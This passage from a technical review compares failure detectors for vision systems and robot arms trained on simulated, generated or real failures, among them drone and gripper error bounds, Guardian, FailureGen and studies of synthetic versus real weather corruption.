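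Like any predictor that reads only outputs, the classifier can't flag a car that the detector never found. Such a car is never a candidate for flagging, so it doesn't lower the average precision either. Ramanagopal and colleagues don't report what share of all missed cars their system flags. Adding the flagged cars to the detectors' output raised the F1 score on KITTI from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN, and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. The tracker and the pair of cameras often flagged different cars. For RRC, the tracker led to 1,335 flags and the cameras to 1,509, with only 493 in common, so a system using just one method would have missed many of the cars the other found.

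The detectors themselves were trained only on game images, and their average precision on KITTI was between 0.45 and 0.68. Some of the misses the classifier caught therefore came from the detectors' own sim-to-real gap. A car maker's detector, trained on real streets, would miss fewer cars and perhaps different ones. The experiment also did not include a classifier trained on real failures and tested on the same recordings. Ramanagopal and colleagues did train a version on KITTI, but they ran it on unlabeled recordings from KITTI and Oxford. For the RRC detector, it flagged 6,272 misses in overcast Oxford images and 5,798 in sunny ones, but without labels, the number of correct flags is unknown.

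### Error bounds, a drone and a gripper

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor of task failures in thousands of simulated environments, each with its own arrangement of obstacles or objects. They tried to guarantee in advance how often the predictor would be wrong. The robot runs its whole task in each environment, and the predictor errs if it misses a failure or raises an alarm in a successful run.

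The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a family of similar networks from which the researchers draw one at random:

E ≤ Ê + √( (K + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )

E is the expected error in new environments, Ê is the error in the training environments, and N is the number of training environments. K measures how far training moved the family from a starting version, which the researchers had trained on other environments. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If N is 10,000, δ is 1% and K is 50, the root is 5.5 percentage points, so a training error of 8% gives an upper bound of 13.5% on the expected error in new environments. Conformal calibration needs less data, but its guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses the target error rate. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to the particular training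 set drawn, except with probability δ.

Like conformal calibration, the bound holds only for new cases from the same source as the data used to compute it, so a bound computed in simulation gives no guarantee in a laboratory. Farid and colleagues therefore tested it on two physical robots.

The first robot was a small drone that had to avoid obstacles. The researchers trained the predictor in 20,000 simulated environments, half for the starting version and half for the bound. The simulator replayed movements recorded on the real drone. The predictor used the four latest depth images, which arrived 20 times a second, and had to raise the alarm half a second before a crash, the time the drone needed to stop. In one setting, the obstacles were placed at random. In the other, some obstacles were hidden behind others, and the drone chose a curved path from a single image taken at the start.

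The second machine was a robot arm that had to pick up a mug. The researchers trained the predictor in 10,000 simulated scenes with mugs of random size and colour, and added noise to the simulated images. They then tested it on 18 real mugs with a colour and depth camera on the arm's wrist. The arm failed if it didn't lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. They repeated this with three controllers of different quality.

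| Setting | Guaranteed error, at most | Error in simulation | Error on the real machine | Real failures flagged | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 2 of 2 | 1 in 13 successes |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 9 of 9 | 2 in 6 |
| Arm, best controller | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4 of 4 | 2 in 26 |
| Arm, middle controller | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 6 of 7 | 3 in 23 |
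| Arm, worst controller | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 11 of 12 | 3 in 18 |

Altogether, the predictors flagged 32 of 34 real failures and raised 11 false alarms in 86 successful runs. Only one error rate exceeded its bound (13.3% against 13.0%), and the excess means little because one error in 30 trials changes the rate by 3.3 points. The tests are also too small for a rate below its bound to be good evidence that the bound holds. For example, a drone predictor with a true error rate of 20%, well above its bound, would make at most one error in 15 trials about one time in six.

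The drone experiment is also a weaker test of vision than it looks, because the predictor never received an image from a real camera. Even in the real flights, a motion capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and software computed the depth images from those positions. The flights tested whether the simulator modeled the drone's movements correctly, but they hardly tested the sim-to-real gap in the images.

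The arm did use a real camera, and its results are the better evidence that a predictor can learn from rendered images and work on real ones. The failure rates in simulation were also fairly close to the real ones. The three controllers failed in 13%, 23% and 40% of real trials, compared with about 12%, 22% and just under half in simulation. However, the arm worked at close range with one kind of object, and the researchers trained no predictor on real failures for comparison.

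The method works only for robots that fail often, as these did. With 10,000 environments and δ at 1%, the margin in the formula is 2.2 percentage points even when K is zero, which is far larger than the failure rate of a robot that fails in one run out of 1,000. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that a robot with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large number of training samples. They also derived a version of the bound that weights missed failures and needless alarms separately, because plain error can favour a predictor that never warns, even when failures are not very rare. In their example, a robot observes one of two random numbers between −1 and 1 and fails when they add up to more than 1, which happens in 12.5% of cases. Failure is never more likely than success whatever the robot observes, so the predictor with the lowest error never raises an alarm, even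 with unlimited data.

### Synthetic and real training images compared

Two research groups each trained one network twice, once on synthetic images and once on real ones, and tested both versions on real images. Their networks recognise damaged images, which is easier than predicting errors, but the comparison isolates the effect of the training data.

In *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues built a network that marks the dirty part of an image from a car's wide-angle parking camera, which mud and water easily soil, so that the car can wash the lens. They trained it on 8,000 real images taken through dirty lenses, 8,000 images with dirt from a generative network, or both, and tested it on 2,000 real images. An earlier dirt detector, *SoilingNet* (2019), had also added generated images to its training data.

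Hatfalvi (2022), in *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, trained a network to label each pixel as sharp, out of focus, blurred by motion, overexposed or underexposed. For the synthetic version of the network, she simulated bad exposure by multiplying the pixel values of normal photographs by one number and adding another. The real version used photographs taken with the wrong exposure. She tested both versions on 218 images from public collections, then repeated the comparison with images from the camera on a mobile robot's arm.

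| Test on real images | Trained on synthetic damage | Trained on real damage | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens dirt, car cameras | 47.4% | 74.0% | 91.7% |
| Blur and exposure, public photographs | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Blur and exposure, the robot's own camera | 85.0% | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The dirt and exposure experiments use different measures, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. Training on generated dirt alone gave poor results. Adding it to real dirt improved the score a great deal, and the larger number of images doesn't explain the gain, because the score stayed below 80% when Uřičář and colleagues doubled the real set by flipping images and changing their contrast.

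The way they collected real dirt suggests a reason. They applied dirt to a lens, had drivers take the car out for a while, and repeated this, which was inconvenient to do in every kind of place. The real images therefore covered a limited range of scenes, and the generator could add dirt to many more. But the generator had itself learned from real dirty images, so this method still needs a collection of real examples to extend. The test images are real photographs, but people applied the dirt in them, and dirt that builds up in normal driving may look different.

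Bad exposure is easier to imitate than dirt. On the public photographs, synthetic and real training data gave practically the same result. On the robot's camera, training on real data gave a result five points better, although that test had only 50 images.

The choice of camera mattered more. Hatfalvi first ran the network she had trained on the public collections, with real and synthetic exposures combined, on the robot's images. It recognised 20% of the overexposed pixels and 2% of the underexposed ones, compared with 97% and 94% on the public test images. Real photographs from a different camera were thus a poor substitute for the robot's own images, whereas synthetic exposures made from the robot's own images came close to real ones. A team with a few hundred clean images from its own robot may do better to corrupt those than to download a large set of real failures from elsewhere.

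### Alarms on images that the model got right

Uřičář and colleagues show a street seen through a large water drop. A network still detects the bus behind the drop, but the road segmentation fails. Hatfalvi's thesis measures how many correct predictions are rejected when a system flags image damage instead of errors. Her perception model predicts from an image whether a robot could take a block from a pile without disturbing the others. She connected the exposure and blur network to it and treated every damaged image as a failure. In the motion-blur test, the perception model was right in 17 of 21 cases, but the combined system rejected all 21, so a robot would have stopped 17 times unnecessarily to avoid four mistakes. The combined system also rejected all 21 overexposed cases, of which the perception model had got nine right.

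She also trained a predictor on real images. She photographed 20 piles of blocks under three light directions and from three camera angles, ran the perception model on every image, and labelled where it was wrong. The best of 11 training runs correctly predicted whether the model was wrong for 83.6% of the examples from held-out piles. A version trained without one of the light directions reached 87.1% on that direction, and one trained without one of the camera angles reached 82.2% on that angle, but in both tests the training data included the same piles under other lights or from other angles.

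The scores fell when Hatfalvi collected new piles. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of successes that the predictor gets right, was 66% to 77% in the tests of light direction and 42% to 48% in the tests of camera angle. Guessing gives 50%. She warns that these figures could change a lot with more data, but they give some reason to doubt that real failures always make better training data. Sixteen piles of blocks provide few distinct situations, and a simulator could have rendered thousands.

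### Camera faults in real rain

*Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, 2026) tests a camera-fault detector on both injected and real faults. The detector computes simple statistics from each frame, such as image sharpness and how many tracked points survive from one frame to the next. A hidden Markov model, which estimates an unobserved state from a series of measurements, then classifies the camera as normal, degrading, faulty or recovering. On real frames with artificial blur, bad exposure or pasted-in obstructions, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.85 to 0.89, and it recognised faults three to six frames late. On recordings of real rain, its obstruction detector reached 0.95.

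The real-rain test covered only one kind of fault, so its higher score doesn't show that real faults are easier to detect. In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues fitted the detector to one real recording and tested it on another, a baseline that transfer studies usually lack. Balanced accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.90, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for detectors fitted to the recording under test. Detectors can thus lose accuracy between two real drives, so part of a drop between synthetic and real images comes from testing on a new recording.

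The same work shows a problem with automatic labels. Engineers who lack true answers sometimes run a larger model and count every disagreement as an error by the smaller one. Roy and colleagues scored four versions of an object detector this way, with the largest as the reference, and the scores ranged from 0.73 to 1.00. All four scored between 0.19 and 0.22 when compared with human-made object annotations on 500 rainy frames, and their order changed. The scores were low partly because the annotations came from radar and fitted the camera images only roughly. But a predictor trained on labels made by comparing models would have learned when two detectors disagree, which in rain was only weakly related to whether either was right.

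The main experiment by Roy and colleagues shows how a manufactured dataset can contain a pattern that real data lacks. They suspected that camera faults and heavy computing load occur together, for instance because rough ground both throws mud at the lens and makes the controller work harder. They scheduled heavy load to coincide with the faults and built a program that uses signs of a fault to anticipate the load and switch to a faster detector. Its rate of missed deadlines was 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points lower than that of a program that treated faults and load as unrelated. They then looked for the pattern in eight real recordings, using three measures of computing load. None of the 24 tests found it after correction for multiple tests and a repeat measurement. A failure predictor trained on their schedule could have learned the shortcut of predicting failure from the load alone.

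### Perturbations aimed at the model

Fog and mud damage an image without regard to which network will read it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed from the perception model itself to make its output worse. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, used such perturbations to train a monitor for object detectors. They change a clean image x to

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

J is the detector's training loss, which rises as its answers get worse, and ∇J gives the direction to change each pixel to raise that loss. The sign keeps only whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss, and ε sets the size of the step. The detector then processes both images, and the monitor learns to tell from the detector's activations which of the two objects came from the altered image. The detector stays unchanged.

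Wilson and colleagues label every altered image 1 and every clean one 0, whether or not the detector fails. Their tests on real photographs measure how well the monitor separates objects of classes the detector learned from objects of classes it didn't, rather than how well it predicts errors. For a detector trained on a large set of driving images, the monitor's AUROC was 0.96 and 0.94 on two collections of unfamiliar objects, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for the best earlier method. For a second detector, trained on everyday photographs, the monitor did better than the earlier method on one collection (0.94 against 0.88) but worse on the other (0.87 against 0.89).

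The monitor had seen no unfamiliar objects in training, so this is a case of transfer from manufactured examples to photographs. Wilson and colleagues attribute it to the layers they monitor, which rescale their values with averages recorded during training. An unfamiliar input disrupts the rescaling and produces unusually large activations. The perturbed images may do something similar. The explanation has some support, since monitoring four layers chosen for this reason usually worked better than monitoring all 60.

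If the step size ε is very small, the monitor can't tell the two images apart, and if it is very large, the change destroys the content of the image. Values between 4 and 8 worked well for one detector design, and Wilson and colleagues used 1 for another. They found the good range using the same unfamiliar objects they tested on, so an engineer without such a collection might choose a worse value. They didn't train a monitor on real unfamiliar objects for comparison, but they note that such monitors can perform much worse if the objects met later differ from those in training.

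The familiar and unfamiliar objects in the driving test also differed in image source. The familiar ones came from images taken on the road, and the unfamiliar ones from general photo collections. A monitor could score well partly by detecting that a picture doesn't look like a view through a windscreen, which would be little help with an unfamiliar object lying in the road.

ObsNet, a monitor for segmentation networks by Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), is trained with adversarial changes confined to part of the image. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compares three ways of training it, again testing on unfamiliar objects. The local perturbations raised one detection score only from 95.0 to 95.4 on one benchmark and from 87.7 to 88.2 on another. Training on generated scenes with unfamiliar content raised the same score to 96.3 and 96.9.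 The generated scenes helped more because they contained the kind of content the monitor would later have to detect, while the perturbations only disrupted the network.

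## Failure detectors for robot arms trained on simulated and generated video

Most failure detectors for robot arms judge task failures, because anyone watching can usually see when an arm fails. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup, or the cup lands on the floor. The detectors receive camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and report whether the arm has carried it out. Many newer arms also have no separate perception output to check, because one network turns images directly into movements, as OpenVLA does.

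To create these failures, researchers have to produce a wrong movement and its physical consequences. Fogging a photograph isn't enough, because the images of a dropped cup can be perfectly sharp. The timing also differs, since most of these detectors recognise a failure only once it has happened. The robot can still pick up a dropped cup at that point, but it's too late to keep a glass from breaking.

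Most of these detectors are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They have learned from vast numbers of internet pictures and can often recognise a dropped cup without any training on robots, so training them on simulated or generated failures is worthwhile only if they then detect failures better.

### Wrong movements in a simulator

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) starts from scripted, successful runs in RLBench, a simulator with ready-made tasks for robot arms. Each run consists of keyframes, the positions the arm passes through. Software changes the run in one of seven ways: the gripper doesn't close, it lets go early, the arm stops in the wrong place, it turns by the wrong angle, it doesn't turn at all, it does the steps in the wrong order, or it handles the wrong object. The simulator then checks whether the task failed, and the label records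 the result. The dataset has about 49,000 examples from 79 tasks, each with images, a question and an answer that explains the failure.

They fine-tuned a vision-language model on these examples, mixed with ordinary questions about internet pictures, and tested it on RoboFail, a collection of real failures by a robot arm. The fine-tuned model judged 64.3% of cases correctly. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, judged 57.1% correctly with five worked examples in the prompt and 55.4% without them.

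AHA's lead over GPT-4o depends on how the researchers ran GPT-4o. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, also tested GPT-4o on RoboFail, where it correctly judged 80% of the arm's actions. The two groups prepared the test differently, and the image layout may matter. Duan and colleagues tile all frames and camera views into one picture. When Pacaud and colleagues compared layouts for their own detector, it judged actions with 74% accuracy from tiled images and 83% from separate images. They couldn't rerun AHA because Duan and colleagues haven't released the model.

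Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations stay close to the failure types in its training data.

### Changing the words instead of the video

Pacaud and colleagues also disturb simulated runs, using four kinds of faulty action across 52 RLBench tasks. For real images, they used BridgeDataV2, a large set of recordings of real arms. Its demonstrations succeed, and the team could not go back and make the recorded arms fail. They considered editing the images but judged current editing models too unreliable about physics.

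One method turned recordings of successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction and leaving the images alone. If an arm puts a carrot on a plate, the new instruction might ask for the carrot in a bowl. In other cases, the method kept the instruction and replaced the last image with the first, so that the arm appears to have achieved nothing. It also played successes backwards, changing "open drawer" to "close drawer", which gave about 20% more successful examples.

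The detector, called Guardian, also checks plans. Before the arm moves, it judges whether a list of steps would complete the task. Researchers made bad plans by removing a step, swapping the order of steps, adding a contradictory step, or naming the wrong object or destination.

The altered recordings are easy to make and look realistic because they come from real footage. The detector can learn from them to compare images with text, but only the simulated half of the training set shows missed grasps.

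### Guardian on real arms

Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on about 18,200 simulated and 12,700 altered real examples, and tested it on three sets of real images. The table gives the share of cases Guardian judged correctly.

| Real test set | Cases | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, actions | 153 | 80% | 86% |
| RoboFail, plans | 30 | 67% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail, actions | 140 | 77% | 77% |
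| UR5-Fail, plans | 140 | 85% | 89% |
| RoboVQA, actions | 357 | 79% | 85% |

The actions in UR5-Fail come closest to field failures. A controller ran 16 tasks on a real arm without human help, and people labelled each step afterwards. Guardian only equalled GPT-4o on these actions. The RoboFail failures came from people steering the arm remotely. The bad plans in UR5-Fail were made by the same procedure as the training plans, so Guardian's 89% on the UR5-Fail plans measures performance on manufactured failures.

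Pacaud and colleagues then trained the same network on each source separately. These figures average the scores for actions and plans, except on RoboVQA, which has only actions.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Neither source alone reliably improved on the untrained model, and training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy on RoboVQA by nine points. Training on both raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on every test set. A plausible reason is that the simulator supplied the physical failures and the recordings supplied the look of real cameras. The combined training set is also larger, and Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data, so size probably explains part of the gain.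 The RoboFail result is unreliable because the 30 plans make up half of the average, so a single plan moves it by 1.7 points.

Guardian detects some kinds of failure much better than others. Across four test sets, it recognised 76% of failed actions and raised false alarms on 9% of successful ones. It caught 89% of imprecise grasps and only 61% of cases where the arm handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state. Most cases in those sets were created artificially, so the figures may not hold for real arms. Even if they do, Guardian would catch about 38 failures and raise about 86 false alarms per 1,000 steps on an arm that fails at one step in 20.

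A false alarm here makes the robot repeat or replan a step that had gone well. Pacaud and colleagues measured the effect on a real arm with three tasks they had not used in training. After each alarm, the arm could try again, up to three times. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the arm was working.

| Checker | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
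| Same network, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Much of the benefit in the disturbed runs came from having any checker, since even the untrained network raised successes from 9 to 25. In undisturbed runs the untrained checker reduced successes, but after training on manufactured failures it increased them compared with having no checker. The trials are small and come from one laboratory, but they measure completed tasks, which matter more to a robot's owner than detection scores. Guardian writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which takes 4.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so it can check finished steps but is too slow to stop a failure in progress, such as a falling cup.

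### Failures from a video generator

In this research, a world model is a video generator that takes a starting image and a series of robot movements and predicts the frames that follow. By changing the movements, researchers can generate video of a failure in a realistic scene without programming a simulator or breaking anything.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, built Dream2Fix, a pipeline that generates videos of failures using only recordings of successes. Around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, the software delays the closing, weakens it, cancels it, or shifts the arm sideways. A world model called Ctrl-World then generates the video. Li and colleagues chose these four failures partly because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so they may not be the failures that robot arms have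 most often.

The clips then go through four automatic checks. A vision-language model compares each clip with the successful original and judges whether it shows a failure without severe distortion. Another network estimates the arm's movement from the frames, and the software compares this estimate with the movement given to the generator. The other two checks look for impossible joint positions or speeds and for points that jump between frames. Together, the four checks rejected 41.9% of the clips and left more than 120,000 examples.

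Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on the generated clips. Its accuracy in telling success from failure rose from 56.7% to 95.0% on generated test clips, but fell from 93% to 82% on 100 real runs. The fall may overstate the loss in detection ability, because they describe the real runs as a failure test set. If nearly all of the runs are failures, the model could have scored well before training by answering "fail" too readily. Still, these results give no evidence that the generated clips improved detection on real video. Training did improve the proposed corrections, whose score on real runs rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

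The filter may have limited what the detector could learn, because Li and colleagues used the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check the clips and as the starting point for the detector. Failures too subtle for that model to detect would tend to drop out of the training set, although during the check it could compare each clip with a successful attempt.

### Generators that turn failures into successes

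World models are also biased toward success, which makes filtering necessary. Because robot recordings contain mostly successes, a generator can learn that a gripper near a cup usually ends up holding it, whatever the movement data indicate. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of video generators with movements or descriptions that should lead to failure, such as releasing an object too early. The six versions driven by movement data showed the failure in only 13% to 49% of cases.

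Further training on successful demonstrations lowered one version of the DreamDojo generator's score for preserving failures from 48.7% to 23.1%, even as its rate of completing tasks when the movements were correct rose from 14% to 92%. Automatic judges scored the videos and agreed with human experts in more than 85% of a held-out sample.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found the same bias in Ctrl-World, the generator Dream2Fix uses. They ran altered movements on a physical arm to confirm that the movements failed, then used the generator to predict the outcomes. After training on successful recordings of the scene, the generator produced video resembling success for 65 of 71 failures. The automatic measure used for this count probably overcounts successes. In a later test, it classified 13 of 15 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human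 raters did so for eight.

Training on real failures reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues added 90 failed runs and 24 altered runs that had succeeded anyway. On held-out cases, success-like predictions fell to 10 of 30, compared with 27 of 30 for a generator trained further on successes alone. The improvement on a cup task didn't clearly carry over to picking up a cube. Training a generator to depict failures may therefore require dozens of real failures for each kind of task.

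The bias can make labels wrong. If researchers label a clip by the movement they fed into the generator, and the generator shows a success where that movement should have failed, the detector trains on a successful grasp marked "failure".

### Replaying a real failure in a new scene

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, start from real failures instead of invented ones. Their robot has two arms. One picks up a reel of electronic components and passes it to the other, which places it on a stack. They had 80 recordings, of which 45 were clean and 35 contained a missed pick-up, a slip or a drop during the handover. They fine-tuned a world model on 66 of these, failures included, and then made new clips as follows:

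1. Mark the start and end of the failure in a failed recording, the donor.
2. Choose a successful recording, the host, at the same step of the task and with a compatible arrangement of arms and objects.
3. Insert the donor's movement into the host's, starting from the host arm's own position so that the arm doesn't jump.
4. Give the world model the host's first image and the combined movement, and generate 3.2 seconds of video.
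5. Label whatever the video shows, and discard clips with serious visual faults.

In one example, the robot arm drops a reel outside the bin in the donor clip and carries a blue reel safely in the host clip. The generated clip shows the blue reel falling onto the table in the host's scene.

Santhosh and colleagues paired each of 27 donors with two hosts and generated every pair twice, which gave 108 candidates. They kept 75 as failure clips, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one and were labeled accordingly. Reviewers rejected only 9.8% of clips as unusable across all their experiments with this robot, so many of the 33 candidates left out were probably coherent videos without a suitable failure, such as ones in which the arm succeeded despite the inserted movement.

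Vision-language models propose labels for the generated videos and people check them, because no simulator has recorded the true outcome. Labelling by the visible event suits a detector that judges images, because a video of a slip is an example of a slip whatever movement produced it. It is less suitable for a predictor that should warn of failures in advance. If the gripper opens and the reel hangs in the air, "no failure" is the right label for the video, but a predictor trained on it learns, falsely, that opening the gripper doesn't drop the object.

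The researchers trained a failure detector on the 66 real episodes, with and without the 75 generated clips, and tested it on a separate real session with 36 failures and 41 clean episodes.

| Training data | Failures found | Clean episodes with an alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 | 0.04 |
| Real, one normal frame per failure frame | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 | 0.31 |
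| Real, five normal frames per failure frame | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| Real and generated, one normal frame per failure frame | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

The untrained detector found 25 failures by raising alarms in every episode. The two versions trained only on real data differ in the number of normal frames and the length of training, and those settings alone raised the count from 21 to 28. Adding generated clips raised it by less, from 28 to 33, so further tuning of the real-data training might have closed some of the gap.

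Every labelled frame from a generated clip was a failure, so the detector could have learned to treat the generator's visual traces as a sign of failure. Real video lacks those traces, so this shortcut can't explain the five extra failures the detector found, but it could have helped prevent false alarms on clean episodes.

### What 36 failures can support

A recall of 33 out of 36 is 92%, but with so few events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. For 28 out of 36 the range is 62% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap. Both detectors were tested on the same failures, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The evidence for the augmented detector is strongest if it caught every failure the other did and five more. Even then, if the two were equally good, one of them would catch all five by chance about one time in 16. The evidence is weaker if each caught some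 failures that the other missed.

The drop in alarms from five to none gives the same odds of one in 16. No alarms in 41 clean episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, or 70 needless stops in every 1,000 clean handovers. The count covers only clean episodes, so alarms raised before or after the failure in a failed episode would lower a detector's average precision but not add to the count.

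The test labels add some doubt. People had reviewed only some of them, and Santhosh and colleagues corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives. They scored every detector on the same final set, but if they mostly inspected one detector's alarms, the changes may have favoured it. All the test failures also came from one session with one robot and one task.

The experiment is still better evidence than most in this field, because it tests on real failures and compares against real training data. The results support adding generated clips to real failures, but don't show that the clips can replace them, since both the world model and the donors depended on real failures. The method also can't produce a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. One such failure, a reel dropped during transport, occurred in the test session, and the researchers left it out of the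 scoring because it fitted none of their categories. Simulation can fill such gaps. Santhosh and colleagues describe FailSafe as pairing simulated failures with recovery movements, then running the recoveries in the simulator to check that they work.

### Three more tasks

Santhosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on three tasks from ViFailback, a dataset of real robot failures collected largely by remote control. They fine-tuned two sizes of a vision-language model on real recordings, with and without added generated clips. The table shows the share of failures each model recognised.

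| Task | Smaller model, real only | Smaller model, with generated | Larger model, real only | Larger model, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object into a box | 93.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Can into a drawer | 82.5% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| Vial and test tube into a rack | 53.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% |

The researchers picked these tasks after a first round of screening, so the gains may be larger than they would be on randomly chosen tasks. They also report accuracy, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 failures and 15 successes per task, with every success classified correctly. On such a set, a model that always predicted failure would be 89% accurate, better than either model on the rack task. Fifteen successes are also too few to show whether the generated clips raised the false alarm rate.

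The clips helped most with the drawer, where a failure can leave a can lying on the table, and did little for the rack, where a tube may narrowly miss its slot. Guardian was also weakest on failures that left the right object in slightly the wrong place.

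## The same vision model compared under artificial and real conditions

A predictor trained on artificial fog can catch failures in real fog only if both kinds of fog make the perception model fail on similar images. Researchers can test this without training a predictor by running perception models under artificial and real conditions and comparing the errors. Most of these comparisons use average scores, which are easier to collect than matching errors on individual images but don't show whether the failures occur on similar images.

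### Segmentation in artificial and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares segmentation networks in artificial and real bad weather. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in ordinary weather. The comparison covers 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

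For the artificial conditions, the researchers applied the 15 common corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The real conditions came from ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. The researchers scored each network on both sets by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones (mean intersection over union), then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores across networks. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

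| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing networks, so researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. They add that this doesn't hold for every type of corruption. Two other accuracy measures gave similar overall results, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. A network's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

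The two weak correlations have plausible causes. The brightness corruption lightens an image, while night darkens it and adds street lamps and headlamps. The common set's fog does not obscure distant objects more than near ones. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice on the image, predicted scores in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it can stand in for. Artificial snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person, so appearance may be a poor guide too.

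These correlations are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. With 26 networks, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.72 and 0.94 for snow, and between about zero and 0.65 for fog. Many of the networks are also closely related, such as six sizes of the SegFormer design, so they provide fewer than 26 independent cases. The tests covered only one severity, and the common set has no rain to compare with ACDC's.

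### Equal averages, different failures

A correlation across networks helps an engineer choose a network, but a failure predictor monitors only one network and must predict which images that network will fail on and where in those images it will fail.

Suppose a researcher has two photographs of each of ten streets, one in clear air and one in real fog, and adds artificial fog to the clear one. The network misses a pedestrian on three streets in each foggy set:

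| Street | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | missed | found |
| 3 | missed | missed |
| 4 to 8 | found | found |
| 9 and 10 | found | missed |
| Share found | 70% | 70% |

On streets 1 and 2, a pedestrian in a pale coat stands close to the robot, and only the uniform artificial fog hides her. On streets 9 and 10 she is far away, and real fog obscures distant objects more. A predictor that had learned the artificial failures perfectly would flag streets 1, 2 and 3. In real fog it would catch one of the three failures and raise false alarms on two of the seven streets where the vision model works.

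The correlation across networks wouldn't show whether a network fails on the same streets in both sets. If each of the three networks missed the pedestrian on the same number of streets in both sets, say one for the best network and five for the worst, the correlation would be 1 even if the streets were different.

A better measure for this purpose is error consistency, which Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use to compare the mistakes of people and networks. It corrects for agreement by chance:

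κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means the mistakes fall on exactly the same images, and 0 means they overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the results agree on six of the ten streets. Two unrelated sets of results with 30% failures each would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of streets. So κ is (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05.

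Error consistency can only be calculated from pairs of images that show the same scene under both conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues' corrupted and real bad-weather images show different scenes, so they can't be used for this calculation.

### Rebuilding simulated failures with real objects

One way to get such pairs is to start with a simulated scene and build it in reality. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) did this with household objects in a studio room, using 3D models of the room and each object, and tested the image classifier ResNet-18. The 3DB software renders objects in many positions, lighting conditions and surroundings, runs a vision model on the images, and records which settings make the model fail.

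For each object, they picked ten rendered scenes, five that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They placed the real object in the real room, used a phone app to match the rendered view, and took a photograph. In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

The researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures, so unrelated results would have agreed half the time, whatever the network's accuracy on the photographs. κ is therefore 0.70, strong evidence that the renderer did not cause most of the simulated failures. Imperfect rebuilding probably also explains some of the disagreement.

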